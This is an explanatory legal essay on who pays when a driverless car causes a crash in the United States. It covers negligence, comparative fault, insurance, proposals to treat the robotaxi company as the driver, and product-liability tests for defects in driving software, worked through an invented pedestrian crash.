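# Who pays when a driverless car causes a crash: driver fault, product liability and lawsuits against large companies

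## How crash liability works, and what changes when there is no driver

In the United States, tort law governs who must pay when a car injures someone while software is driving it. Tort law is the set of mostly state-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and collect money for it. Courts developed much of it in cases about cars with human drivers. Companies now operate robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, in Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities. Congress has passed no statute on who pays when one of them crashes, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a May 2026 overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. State courts, legislatures and insurers therefore have to apply older rules to these cars, and they disagree about which rules fit.

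### Who pays for an ordinary crash

Suppose a driver glances at his phone and hits a cyclist. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, that the breach caused the crash, and that she suffered losses. Duty is rarely in doubt, since every driver owes other road users reasonable care. The two sides usually argue about the breach, such as whether he was looking and how fast he was going, and about how much she lost.

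If she wins, the driver owes her compensatory damages to cover her losses, including medical costs, lost pay, and pain and suffering. A jury can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, but this is rare. *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, a US Justice Department survey (Cohen, 2009), found punitive awards in 3% of the tort trials that plaintiffs won.

A crash victim may have been careless too. Most states apply comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage among everyone who contributed to the harm, and reduce the victim's award by her own share. If her losses are $100,000 and a jury assigns her 20% of the fault, she gets $80,000. Many of these states give nothing to a victim whose share passes about half, and a few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault of her own defeats her claim. According to the law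 professor John Goldberg, writing in the online journal Jotwell, car insurers dropped their opposition to comparative fault to weaken a campaign for no-fault insurance, which they liked less. Under no-fault insurance, injured people collect from their own insurers and mostly give up the right to sue.

That campaign stalled after some successes in the 1970s, so a minority of states have no-fault systems today and the rest make payment depend on fault. In the fault states, drivers buy bodily injury liability coverage, which pays for injuries that an at-fault driver inflicts on other people, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Bodily injury liability coverage* (2025). The insurer also hires the driver's lawyer and normally decides whether to settle. It pays only up to the policy limit, which is the maximum for one claim or one crash. The driver is personally liable for anything above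 the limit, according to *Are Bodily Injury Costs Behind the Rise in Auto Insurance?* from the insurance-comparison site The Zebra. But many drivers have too little money or property to be worth suing for, and then the limit is in effect all the money available.

If a driver negligently causes a crash while working, the employer is also liable, even if it did nothing careless itself. A pedestrian hit by a delivery van can therefore sue the delivery firm, which usually has more money, as well as the driver. She can also accuse the firm of its own negligence, for instance in giving the van to someone it knew was a bad driver. McKnight, Hinton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Tort Costs in America* that the liability costs of company vehicles were $58 billion in 2022, and that about 62% of such costs reach injured people while the rest goes to insurers and lawyers. The US Chamber of Commerce,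 a business lobby that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, published the study, and its definition of cost includes insurers' overhead and profit.

Injured people commonly hire a lawyer on a contingency fee, under which the client pays the lawyer a share of any money recovered, and nothing if the case is lost. The California Attorney General's *Limits Automobile Accident Victims' Recovery of Medical Expenses*, the official summary of a proposed ballot measure, describes such fees as common in car cases. Contingency fees let people sue who could not afford to pay a lawyer by the hour, but the lawyer has to judge, before taking a case, whether the likely recovery justifies the work.

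Few claims reach a jury. The driver's insurer assigns an adjuster, who collects the police report and medical bills and makes an offer. If the offer is poor, the cyclist's lawyer sends a demand, and if that fails, files suit. The two sides then go through discovery, in which each must hand over evidence to the other. Most cases settle along the way. Goldberg describes adjusters and plaintiffs' lawyers who deal with one another so often that they have arrived at formulas, which make these cases quick and cheap to resolve. *False, Inflated Drivel*, from the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that opposes limits on lawsuits, adds that the typical car claim ends without a lawyer or a lawsuit, often with payment only for the damage to the car and perhaps some medical bills.

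Court records support this for claims that become lawsuits. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that in the 75 most populous US counties in 1991–92, three out of four tort cases settled and 3% went to trial. In 2024, juries decided between 0% and 2.3% of tort cases in the states that reported figures, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *How Low Can They Go?* Federal courts hear only a small fraction of car cases. Half of the federal car cases from 2014 to 2023 settled and 7% ended in a judgment, according to the Insurance Research Council's *Estimating The Value of Increased Litigation* (2025).

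Most injury payouts are modest. The average payment to an injured third party was $29,100 in mid-2025, up 36% since late 2020, according to claims data quoted in MoneyGeek's *Auto Claims Are Down. Injury Payouts Are Up*. Payouts for rare catastrophic injuries can be far higher, and policy limits and the defendant's wealth matter most in those cases.

### How large car crashes loom in tort law

Car accidents account for over half of tort trials in the United States, almost two-thirds of injury claims and about three-quarters of the money paid in damages, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's *When Cars Crash* (2018). *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) repeats these figures. Engstrom's abstract, reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018), puts the number of road deaths in the country's history at about 3.5 million.

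Her figures are getting old, and the newer ones do not all cover the same thing. The closest match to her payout figure comes from insurers' accounts. Percentages in Casualty Actuarial Society (2025) imply that auto liability losses from 2015 to 2024 were about $1.3 trillion, or roughly 80% of the $1.6 trillion for auto and general liability combined. That total leaves out "claims-made" policies, the type many professionals buy against malpractice suits, so the true share is somewhat lower, probably close to three-quarters.

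CLM, a trade group for people who manage insurance claims, reports a much lower estimate from the Chamber of Commerce, in which car claims made up about 41% of tort costs in 2022 ($215 billion of $529 billion). The Chamber's total includes business disputes, consumer-protection cases and investor suits. Engstrom's share is therefore more useful for understanding what happens to injured people, and the Chamber's for understanding what businesses and households spend on all liability.

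The Insurance Research Council estimates that Americans filed 5.04 million motor-vehicle suits in state courts from 2014 to 2023, about 1.56 million of them in no-fault states. Insurers fund the council, which had state data for only 62% of the population and extrapolated the rest from federal filings, but the estimate is good enough to show the scale. If software takes over much of the driving, a large share of the injury suits in American civil courts will have to be brought against someone other than a driver.

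### Suing over the car itself

Even with a human at the wheel, the car can be to blame. Product liability is a maker's or seller's responsibility for harm that a defective product causes, and it covers three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one copy of the product, such as a badly soldered sensor, that departs from the maker's own design.
- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which every copy of the product shares.
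- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, or about how to use the product safely.

Product makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, which means they are responsible for the harm even without proof of carelessness. Lawyers often describe product liability in general as strict, but for design and warnings, courts in most states look at whether the maker's choices were reasonable, and the tests differ from state to state. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore describes carmakers' liability as primarily negligence-based.

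All three types of defect can occur in a driverless car. Greenberg Traurig gives the examples of a faulty sensor as a manufacturing defect, an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians will do as a design defect, and poor disclosure of the conditions the system can handle as a warning defect. The firm says courts increasingly treat the driving system as the product and apply the standards they would apply to brakes or airbags.

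Goldberg retells a case from Engstrom's article in which a crash that looked ordinary led to a product claim. Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Her parents and their attorney found that a heavy key chain could pull the ignition key out of position while the car was moving, which cut the power steering, the brakes and the airbags. General Motors had fitted the ignition switch for several model years, and at least some of its engineers knew about the problem. The federal safety regulator had data suggesting a pattern of airbag failures in Cobalts but had not acted on it. The lawsuit led to a fine for the company, dismissals and a compensation scheme for other victims.

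Few crash victims bring a product liability case. In Cohen's survey of 2005, there were 9,431 car-accident trials and 268 product trials outside asbestos. Plaintiffs won 64% of the car-accident trials, with a median award of $15,000, and about 20% of the product trials, with a median of $500,000. Two-thirds of the car-accident trials were between individuals, while the defendant in a product trial was nearly always a business. Car-accident suits are routine and cheap compared with product suits. But these figures do not show that the same victim would do worse by suing a manufacturer, because lawyers bring product cases mainly for grave injuries, and the cases that reach trial tend to be the contested ones. Product cases were still rare in 2024, when they made up less than 3% of tort filings in most of the states that reported to the National Center for State Courts.

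### Driver assistance and automated driving

A car that steers itself may still legally have a driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for liability.

At Levels 1 and 2 the car has driver assistance, which may steer and brake, but a human must watch the road and stay responsible throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, as Rachlinski and Wistrich note, though it may look more capable to the driver. From Level 3 upward the car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions without needing a human to watch. A Level 3 system may still ask a person in the car to take over, which raises hard questions when the handover comes too late. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take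 over within its conditions, which may be a mapped part of one city in certain weather. Robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat operate at Level 4.

A person who falls asleep while using Tesla's Autopilot and hits someone is a negligent driver, regardless of what a court finds about the company, but a passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi has done nothing wrong.

### Who stands behind a driverless car

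Take the human out and two familiar routes to payment close. No person was careless at the wheel. Nor is there an employee whose carelessness the law passes up to an employer, since software is neither an employee nor someone a court can find negligent. The injured person has to look at companies, and several may have had a hand in the trip:

- The software developer builds the automated driving system, tests it, and decides when it is fit for the road and when to update it.
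- The carmaker supplies the vehicle, with its brakes and steering. Behind it are the suppliers of parts such as cameras and radar.
- The fleet owner holds title to the cars, and either maintains, cleans and charges them or pays another firm to do so.
- A ride-hailing partner may take the booking through its own app and send a car that another company's software drives.
- Remote staff sit in an operations center and help when the car gets stuck or the police need to reach someone. They are human beings who can be careless, and their employer answers for them in the ordinary way.

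Sometimes one company fills nearly all of these roles, so the victim knows whom to sue. If the roles are split among several companies, their contracts usually contain indemnity clauses, in which one firm promises to cover another's losses, so the company that pays the victim may not bear the final cost. Greenberg Traurig expects victims to face complicated suits against several defendants, in which the carmaker, the supplier of the driving system or the remote operator could each be at fault.

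According to the firm, California, Nevada and Arizona require upward of $5 million in insurance coverage for driverless testing, far more than an ordinary motorist carries.

### One crash to compare the rules

An invented crash makes the differences between the rules easier to see. A robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph along a city street at night. The company that developed its software also owns and runs the car. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the car hits her. She has $300,000 in medical costs and lost pay, and a jury would value her pain and suffering at another $300,000. Her total losses of $600,000 are about twenty times the average injury payment in 2025, and well above the range adjusters settle by formula.

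The car's brakes and sensors worked as their makers intended. An attentive human driver would also have hit the pedestrian, because she appeared too close for a person to see her, react and stop. At 25 mph, a car covers about 37 feet every second. But a month after the crash, the company released new software that would have stopped the car in time. A jury would put 30% of the fault on her for stepping out without looking. Under comparative fault, she can collect at most 70% of her $600,000 in compensatory damages, or $420,000.

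If a careful person had been driving an ordinary car that night, the injured woman would probably have collected nothing from the driver, because negligence requires a lapse and there was none. Her health insurance, if she had any, would have paid part of her medical costs, and she would have had to pay the rest. People disagree about whether she should receive more because the driver was a company's software.

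One view would treat the company as the driver, so that it pays when its car drove less carefully than a competent human would have. Another would treat the car as a product, so that the company pays when the victim can prove a defect, such as software for which a safer design was feasible. In *The Future is Almost Here*, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argue for strict manufacturer responsibility, under which the company or its insurer pays for the injuries its cars cause without proof of fault or defect. Others fear that liability will hold back a safer technology and want legislatures to limit what companies can be made to pay, for example by capping damages or by letting federal law override the state rules under which victims sue.

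## Treating the company as the driver

The simplest approach when a car has no driver is to keep the law of ordinary car crashes and treat the company as the driver. A court asks whether the robotaxi drove as carefully as a person should have, and if it did not, the company pays as a careless driver would. But software cannot be negligent in law, so supporters of this approach have to explain why the company is liable for what the car did.

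One view is that the company itself is driving. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to three US senators, Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles also operate them, through machine agents (the driving system) and human agents (such as remote staff). Suppose a robotaxi requests help at a junction, a remote worker gives it bad advice, and it pulls out into a cyclist. On Smith's account, the company drove badly, and the cyclist does not have to work out whether the worker or the software made the mistake.

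In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, instead propose a legal fiction, a "computer driver" to which a judge or jury can attribute ordinary negligence. The computer driver is negligent whenever it drives with less care than people expect from an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman argued in testimony, reported by AutoVision News, that the manufacturer is then responsible for the harm.

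Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposes nearly the same test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He believes that manufacturers are probably strictly liable today for the harm their machines do, and that this slows the spread of cars that will crash less often than people do. He argues that a manufacturer that can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence, and that the court should judge what the machine did, not how its makers designed it. Abbott sees the test as a reward for safe companies, while Widen and Koopman want it because it makes ordinary claims easier to bring.

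Abbott's premise is doubtful because courts in most US states already ask whether a maker's design choices were reasonable, so his proposal would help companies less than it seems. He argues more convincingly in InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* that a product claim over a driverless car could be very difficult and costly to prove. Strict liability does little for a victim who cannot afford to prove the defect.

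### How a claim would run

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a white Jaguar made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat, as Mixon (2026), in *No box for robot*, recounts. Suppose the car had hit a cyclist as it turned. She would have to prove the same four things as in any negligence claim:

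- Duty: a company that puts a car on the road owes other road users the care that any driver owes them.
- Breach: the car made an illegal U-turn across her path, which a careful driver would not have done. Camera footage or a witness can prove it.
- Causation: if the car had not turned, it would not have hit her.
- Loss: her medical bills and lost pay are what they would be after any other crash.

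If the company is treated as the driver, the injured person never has to show why the software made the car turn. In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) counts this as a main advantage of the approach, because a court can judge an activity more easily than a design.

Treating the company as the driver can make a claim much easier to prove, as a crash in California in October 2021 shows. A test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, federal investigators found that small rounding errors could make the software misjudge the car's location, and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the driving system shutting itself down. If the car had injured someone standing next to the sign, a design claim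 would have required experts to find the rounding problem, while a negligence claim would only have required showing that careful drivers do not hit traffic signs.

The saving matters most in small cases, because a lawyer working for a share of an average injury payment cannot afford to hire software engineers. If the company is treated as the driver, an adjuster can value the claim with the formulas that insurers already use. Koopman's blog post *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) centers on this point, arguing that computer drivers will have everyday mishaps in place of human drivers, and that product liability should return to its more usual role instead of being the only remedy for all of them.

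The companies' own language also supports treating them as drivers, because a company that markets its system as a driver will find it hard to tell a jury that nobody was driving. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, told California regulators that its mission is to be the world's most trusted driver.

Even so, the victim may need the company's records, because the car's logs are often the best evidence of what happened in a crash. Smith gives the example of Cruise, whose robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023 after a hit-and-run driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the first collision, but it neither showed nor mentioned that its car had then dragged her about 20 feet. A jury could find the dragging careless without seeing any code, but it would have to know that the dragging had happened.

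No appeals court has settled whether a company can be sued for negligence as if it were the driver. A motorcyclist brought such a claim in 2018, in *Nilsson v. General Motors*, but the case settled. Some plaintiffs' lawyers now advise pleading negligence alongside defect claims, as in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026). The claim is simplest when the driver's seat is empty. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the human test driver could also be blamed.

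### What state laws settle

Scholars have debated a "reasonable computer driver" standard for years, but no legislature had adopted one by May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. Many states have decided who counts as the operator of a car that drives itself, but their answers differ.

A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system the operator, but only for assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. Florida treats the system as the operator once someone engages it. Tennessee's 2017 act goes beyond traffic law and treats the system as the driver for liability purposes too, as long as it is fully engaged and properly used. California defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage." *Preventing a collision with the future*, an Advocate Magazine article that quotes this definition,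 says that person is arguably the manufacturer or software designer and asks the legislature to make this clear. A company could reply that the passenger engages the technology by starting the ride.

A law that names the driving system as the operator mainly protects people, such as an owner asleep in the back seat, from traffic tickets. It does little for a crash victim, because she cannot sue software. Utah has ruled out such suits with a law, described by Mixon, that forbids any government body, including the courts, to recognize an AI as a legal person. A law that names a company as the operator helps the victim more, even if its drafters were thinking only of tickets. Courts in most states let a plaintiff use a traffic violation as proof or evidence of carelessness, but the defendant must be the one who broke the law. If the company is the operator and its car runs a red light, the company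 has broken the law. In Texas, the company's lawyers would argue that the word "solely" in the statute limits the rule to traffic enforcement, and they might win.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, also want a statute, but their reason is the division of power between the states and the federal government. In the United States, the states license drivers and write the traffic laws, while the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles. When software replaces the driver, the driver becomes a piece of equipment, and responsibility for liability could shift from the states to the federal government. A legal category of computer driver would keep it with the states. The concern is plausible. Smith asks whether the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop a state from requiring automated driving companies to hold the equivalent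 of a driver's license. He lists this among a dozen questions that the bill's wording leaves open.

### California's notices to companies

The San Bruno officers had nobody to cite for the U-turn. California lawmakers had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777) in 2024 to deal with such cases. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an automated car break a state or local traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

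*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets out the procedure for issuing and reporting a notice of noncompliance. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it where the car's registration papers are kept or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

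A notice carries no fine, but it matters because it goes to the DMV, which decides whether the company may operate at all. Under rules it finalized in April 2026, the department can also cut a fleet's size, hours or area, or require a person in the car. But according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do when it gets a notice. Police do not have to send the department a copy, so it relies on companies to report their own violations.

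The law is unsettled on whether an injured person can use a notice in court. The statute, as FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* reproduces it, creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, allows the company to contest the violation, and does not mention civil suits. A company would probably object that a notice is hearsay because it is an officer's allegation made outside court, and a judge might well agree. Even then, the officer could testify about what she saw, and California presumes a lack of due care when breaking a safety law causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

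A notice may therefore be more useful as a lead than as evidence, because it records the time, place and license plate and identifies an officer who was watching. If a company had received ten notices for the same illegal turn before its car hit someone, the victim's lawyer could also argue that the company knew about the problem and left its cars on the road.

The number of notices police have issued since July is unclear. Parking tickets, which an officer can leave on any windshield, are easier to count. Waymo's cars received 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

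In the state's toughest recent step, the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California will also fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). These measures may prevent injuries, but they do not compensate people who are injured.

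### How well the car has to drive

The hardest problem for this view is deciding whether to compare the car with an average human driver, a careful human driver, or the best the machine could have done.

Public comparisons of robotaxis usually set a fleet's crash rate against the average for human drivers. That may be a sensible way to decide whether to allow a fleet on the road, but it is a poor way to decide a lawsuit. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and a driver cannot escape a negligence claim by showing that many others drive just as badly. Koopman and Widen list lower overall risk and the avoidance of negligent driving as separate conditions for an acceptably safe automated car. A fleet that halves the number of injuries in a city will still sometimes run a red light, and a person it hits should not lose her claim because the fleet has prevented other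 injuries.

Widen and Koopman compare the car to an attentive, unimpaired human driver, which is close to the standard courts apply to people now. Most jurors drive, so they can apply this standard without an expert. It also works well for mistakes that no sensible person would make. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly's paper. If one of those stops had caused a crash, a jury could have asked whether a careful driver would have sat there.

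The careful-human standard is too lenient, though, where the machine is better than a person. Waymo's cars use lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and many cameras, and they do not get tired. Under this standard, a company could know of a cheap fix that would prevent some crashes, choose not to make it, and owe nothing as long as a careful person would have crashed too. As the software improves, more of the remaining crashes will be ones that a careful person would also have had, so victims could have fewer and fewer valid claims even though cars still injure people.

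Applying a human standard also treats each crash as one driver's mistake, which fits a fleet badly. Waymo describes its system as the most experienced driver because each car has the driving experience of all of them. A document published by SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, points out that if this is so, a mistake by one car may be one that every car in the fleet would make, and suggests counting it as, say, 200 errors instead of one.

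These points favor judging the car by what the machine could have done. Ordinary negligence law gives this some support, since courts expect people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it. A driver who could see in the dark, for example, would have to brake for what he saw. Smith does not choose a standard, but he expects more of companies than a human driver could manage. After the Cruise crash, he assumed that every company would redesign its cars to sense what was underneath them. He criticizes Waymo, whose cars have since killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggest it had not done so.

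But judging the software by what a machine could have done makes the claim much more expensive to bring. To decide what the software could have done, a jury needs engineers, test records and perhaps the code. It also needs to know which machine to use for comparison. If each company is judged by its own best work, a company with better software is held to a higher standard for the same crash, and victims can use every improvement it releases as evidence against its older cars. Comparing all companies with the best system in service would remove that penalty, but the victim would then have to show how a rival's software would have handled her crash, and the rival has no reason to help her.

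Abbott replies that the standard should rise over time for everyone. Once computers are reliably safer than people, Abbott would judge people against computers, next to which we are all "hasty and awkward," a phrase taken from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. This is consistent but harsh. A person who drove as well as any human can would be negligent for driving worse than a computer, and courts seem unlikely to accept that while millions of people still have to drive to work.

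For everyday claims, the standard of a careful human driver looks like the better choice, because it is the only one that protects victims and keeps small cases worth bringing. People hurt in crashes that only a machine could have avoided could not recover under it, but Widen and Koopman would still let them bring a product liability claim.

The pedestrian in the invented crash is one of them. An attentive driver would have hit her too, so the company owes her nothing under either standard based on a human driver, and her 30% share of the fault doesn't affect the result. A police officer at the scene would probably have found no traffic violation to report in a notice, either.

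Under a machine standard, she has to show that the company could have had software able to stop in time on the night of the crash. The update released a month later suggests that it could. But US courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove negligence, although they may admit it if the company denies that the fix was feasible. She would want the company's records of what it had built and tested, and when. If those records persuade the jury, the company's failure to use the better software caused her whole $600,000 loss, and she collects $420,000 after the 30% reduction. Her argument is then about how the company should have built its software, much as it would be in a product defect claim.

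## Treating the car as a product and proving a defect

If the pedestrian's case depends on how the company built its software, she can sue under product liability. US juries have decided such claims against carmakers for decades, including claims over fuel tanks and ignition switches. Several scholars think the same rules can handle driving software without much help from legislatures.

### The case for keeping existing law

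Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, concluded that current law, though imperfect, is "probably compatible" with automated driving. He expects fewer crashes, with the industry paying for a larger share of them than carmakers do now, because software will make the decisions that drivers used to make. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* took much the same view in 2014, with a few narrow exceptions.

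Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and opposes most laws written for a particular technology. He argues that legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, that the largest companies shape the rules, and that agencies fail to update them. General rules avoid these problems because they do not depend on the tool that caused the harm. If flawed design, programming or instructions caused a crash, a court can apply the rules it applies to any other product.

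Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made the most detailed argument of this kind in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He believes established doctrine already answers most of the questions that commentators treat as open. In NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, he says they are "not as up in the air as everyone is making it seem."

A product liability verdict over a fleet's software gives the company a reason to correct every car it runs, whereas a verdict against one careless driver changes little beyond that driver's insurance premium. Under product liability law, courts have also long held carmakers responsible for injuries that a safer car would have prevented, even when a driver's mistake caused the collision. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, compare these cases to ones in which a driverless car fails to avoid a crash caused by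 another person's error.

A robotaxi company could argue that it provides a service rather than a product. The usual rule covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and the company may own all its cars and sell only rides. Smith lists the legal status of driving software among the questions courts have yet to settle, although Greenberg Traurig reports that courts increasingly treat the driving system as a product. If a court sided with the company, the pedestrian could still sue for negligent design, which does not depend on a sale.

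### Flawed copies and missing warnings

A manufacturing defect is the easiest kind of defect to win a lawsuit over, because the manufacturer is strictly liable for it. Software rarely has one, since every car in a fleet normally runs the same copy and none departs from the design. Geistfeld would still treat a programming error like broken hardware and hold the company strictly liable. The rounding errors that made Pony.ai's test car misjudge its location in 2021 look like a good example, because the company didn't intend the software to do that.

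Warning claims depend on what the company could reasonably have known and whom it could have told. They matter most when a human must supervise the car, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. A robotaxi passenger might have a warning claim if the company knew that its cars handled flooded roads badly and let her book a ride in a storm without warning her. Such claims are of little use to a pedestrian, since the company cannot warn her before she steps into the road.

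### What people expect of the car

In some states, a jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This consumer-expectation test suits a robotaxi that runs a red light, because jurors already know that a car should stop. Smith thinks consumers will expect the system to drive at least as well as they would.

The consumer expectations test works less well when jurors have no experience to draw on. Marchant and Bazzi note that courts have found it a poor fit for complex technology that typical consumers do not understand, and most states have moved to other tests. California still allows it, but only where people know from everyday experience what to expect. Few jurors know how quickly lidar and software should detect a person who comes out from behind a van at night.

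Their expectations may still be high. Smith imagines a car that runs a stop sign and hits a second car, injuring the people in it. If a person was driving the second car responsibly, nobody would think of suing her. If software was driving it, the injured people could argue that it should have noticed the first car wasn't slowing down and taken evasive action, and a jury might agree. Advertising that promises superhuman driving would help their case.

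### Weighing a safer design against its cost

Most states use some form of risk-utility test, under which the jury weighs the dangers of a design against the cost of making it safer. Many of them require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design, and Marchant and Bazzi expect this to be the key question in most lawsuits over driverless cars. The comparison resembles a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence in 1947. For driving software, it can take this form:

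**C + H < P × L**

C is the cost of the safer design, including any loss of usefulness such as slower trips. H is the harm from new crashes the design would cause. P is the number of crashes the design would prevent, and L is the average loss in each. If C + H is less than P × L, leaving out the safer design was unreasonable, and the product is defective.

Suppose a change that helps a fleet detect people behind parked vans would cost $1 million a year and prevent five crashes a year, each with losses of $600,000. The benefit is $3 million, so the company should have made the change. But suppose the change also makes the cars brake hard for shadows, causing six rear-end crashes a year with losses of $400,000 each. H is then $2.4 million, which brings the left side to $3.4 million. That is more than the $3 million benefit, so the company was right to leave the change out. Juries do not work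 with figures this exact, but lawyers on both sides argue about each quantity.

Software makes C look tiny. Smith points out that changing a few lines of code may cost very little, so a plaintiff can make almost any omission sound unreasonable. He also notes that driving software may weigh the risk of a crash against the risk of a delay, and that jurors who learn how a company set that balance might be angry enough to award punitive damages. The company's best answers usually concern testing costs and H.

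In most states, the plaintiff has to prove these quantities. In California, under the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a plaintiff need only show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule shifts the hardest part of the proof to the company, which has the test data and can do the work at lower cost.

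Marchant and Bazzi also see unfairness to the company. Its designers had to choose among almost unlimited possible improvements, while the plaintiff's expert only has to find one that would have prevented a crash that has already happened. They think a capable expert could do so in almost any case. The problem is smaller than it sounds, because the expert still has to defend the proposed change against the company's objections, and the cost of doing so keeps many small claims from being filed.

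### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

A plaintiff may not have to identify the flaw. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, allows a jury to infer a defect when that kind of accident ordinarily results from one and the evidence does not point solely to some other cause. Marchant and Bazzi expect judges and juries to accept a traffic violation by a driverless car as sufficient evidence of a defect. Negligence law has a similar rule, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which Dickinson says proved useful in the lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars.

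The company then has to explain the crash, and it usually has the best information. This doesn't always hurt the company, and Smith cites a New Jersey case in which a carmaker persuaded the court that its own data recorder was unreliable.

This inference makes a product claim over running a red light or making an illegal U-turn almost as simple as a claim that treats the company as the driver. Neither the inference nor that simpler claim works if a careful driver would have hit the pedestrian too. Such a crash is not of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a defect, so she has to prove a defect directly.

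### Why learned software is hard to fault

In older software, programmers wrote the rules, so an expert could sometimes point to the wrong one. Modern driving systems rely heavily on neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the program on examples. Dickinson imagines an automated truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its network classified stopped cars as background scenery. Every line of code may work as intended, and an engineer who reads all the numbers may still be unable to explain the mistake.

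An expert can instead criticize the decisions of the engineers who chose the training examples and tests, and of the managers who decided that the system was ready for certain streets at certain speeds. Those decisions leave records, which the plaintiff can demand in discovery. A plaintiff can therefore bring a design claim over a neural network, but doing so is more like investigating how the company worked than searching for a bug.

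A change that improves one part of the driving can make another worse. In an August 2025 software release, Waymo changed how its system predicts what other road users will do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes treat itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo reported the problem to the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo had sent out a fix by mid-November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and most of the violations happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving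 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A plaintiff's expert who proposes a safer design has to show that it would have worked without making the car worse in other situations. The company can test a proposed change with its own simulations and fleet data, but the expert normally cannot.

It can also be hard to show that a better design would have prevented a particular crash. In February 2016, one of Google's test cars tried to merge in front of a public bus because its software predicted that the bus would yield. The test driver expected the same and did not intervene, but the bus did not yield. Google then changed the software to treat buses as less likely to yield. Smith observes that the new version was less likely to attempt the same maneuver but might still do so. If an update only makes a crash less likely, proving that the newer version is better does not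 prove that it would have prevented the victim's crash.

Some crashes happen in situations that nobody planned for. Marchant and Bazzi describe a car that runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon in the background for a green signal. Product liability covers only foreseeable harm, so the company might argue that it could not have foreseen the balloon. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a jury would accept this argument, because the company knew it was releasing a machine that might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated.

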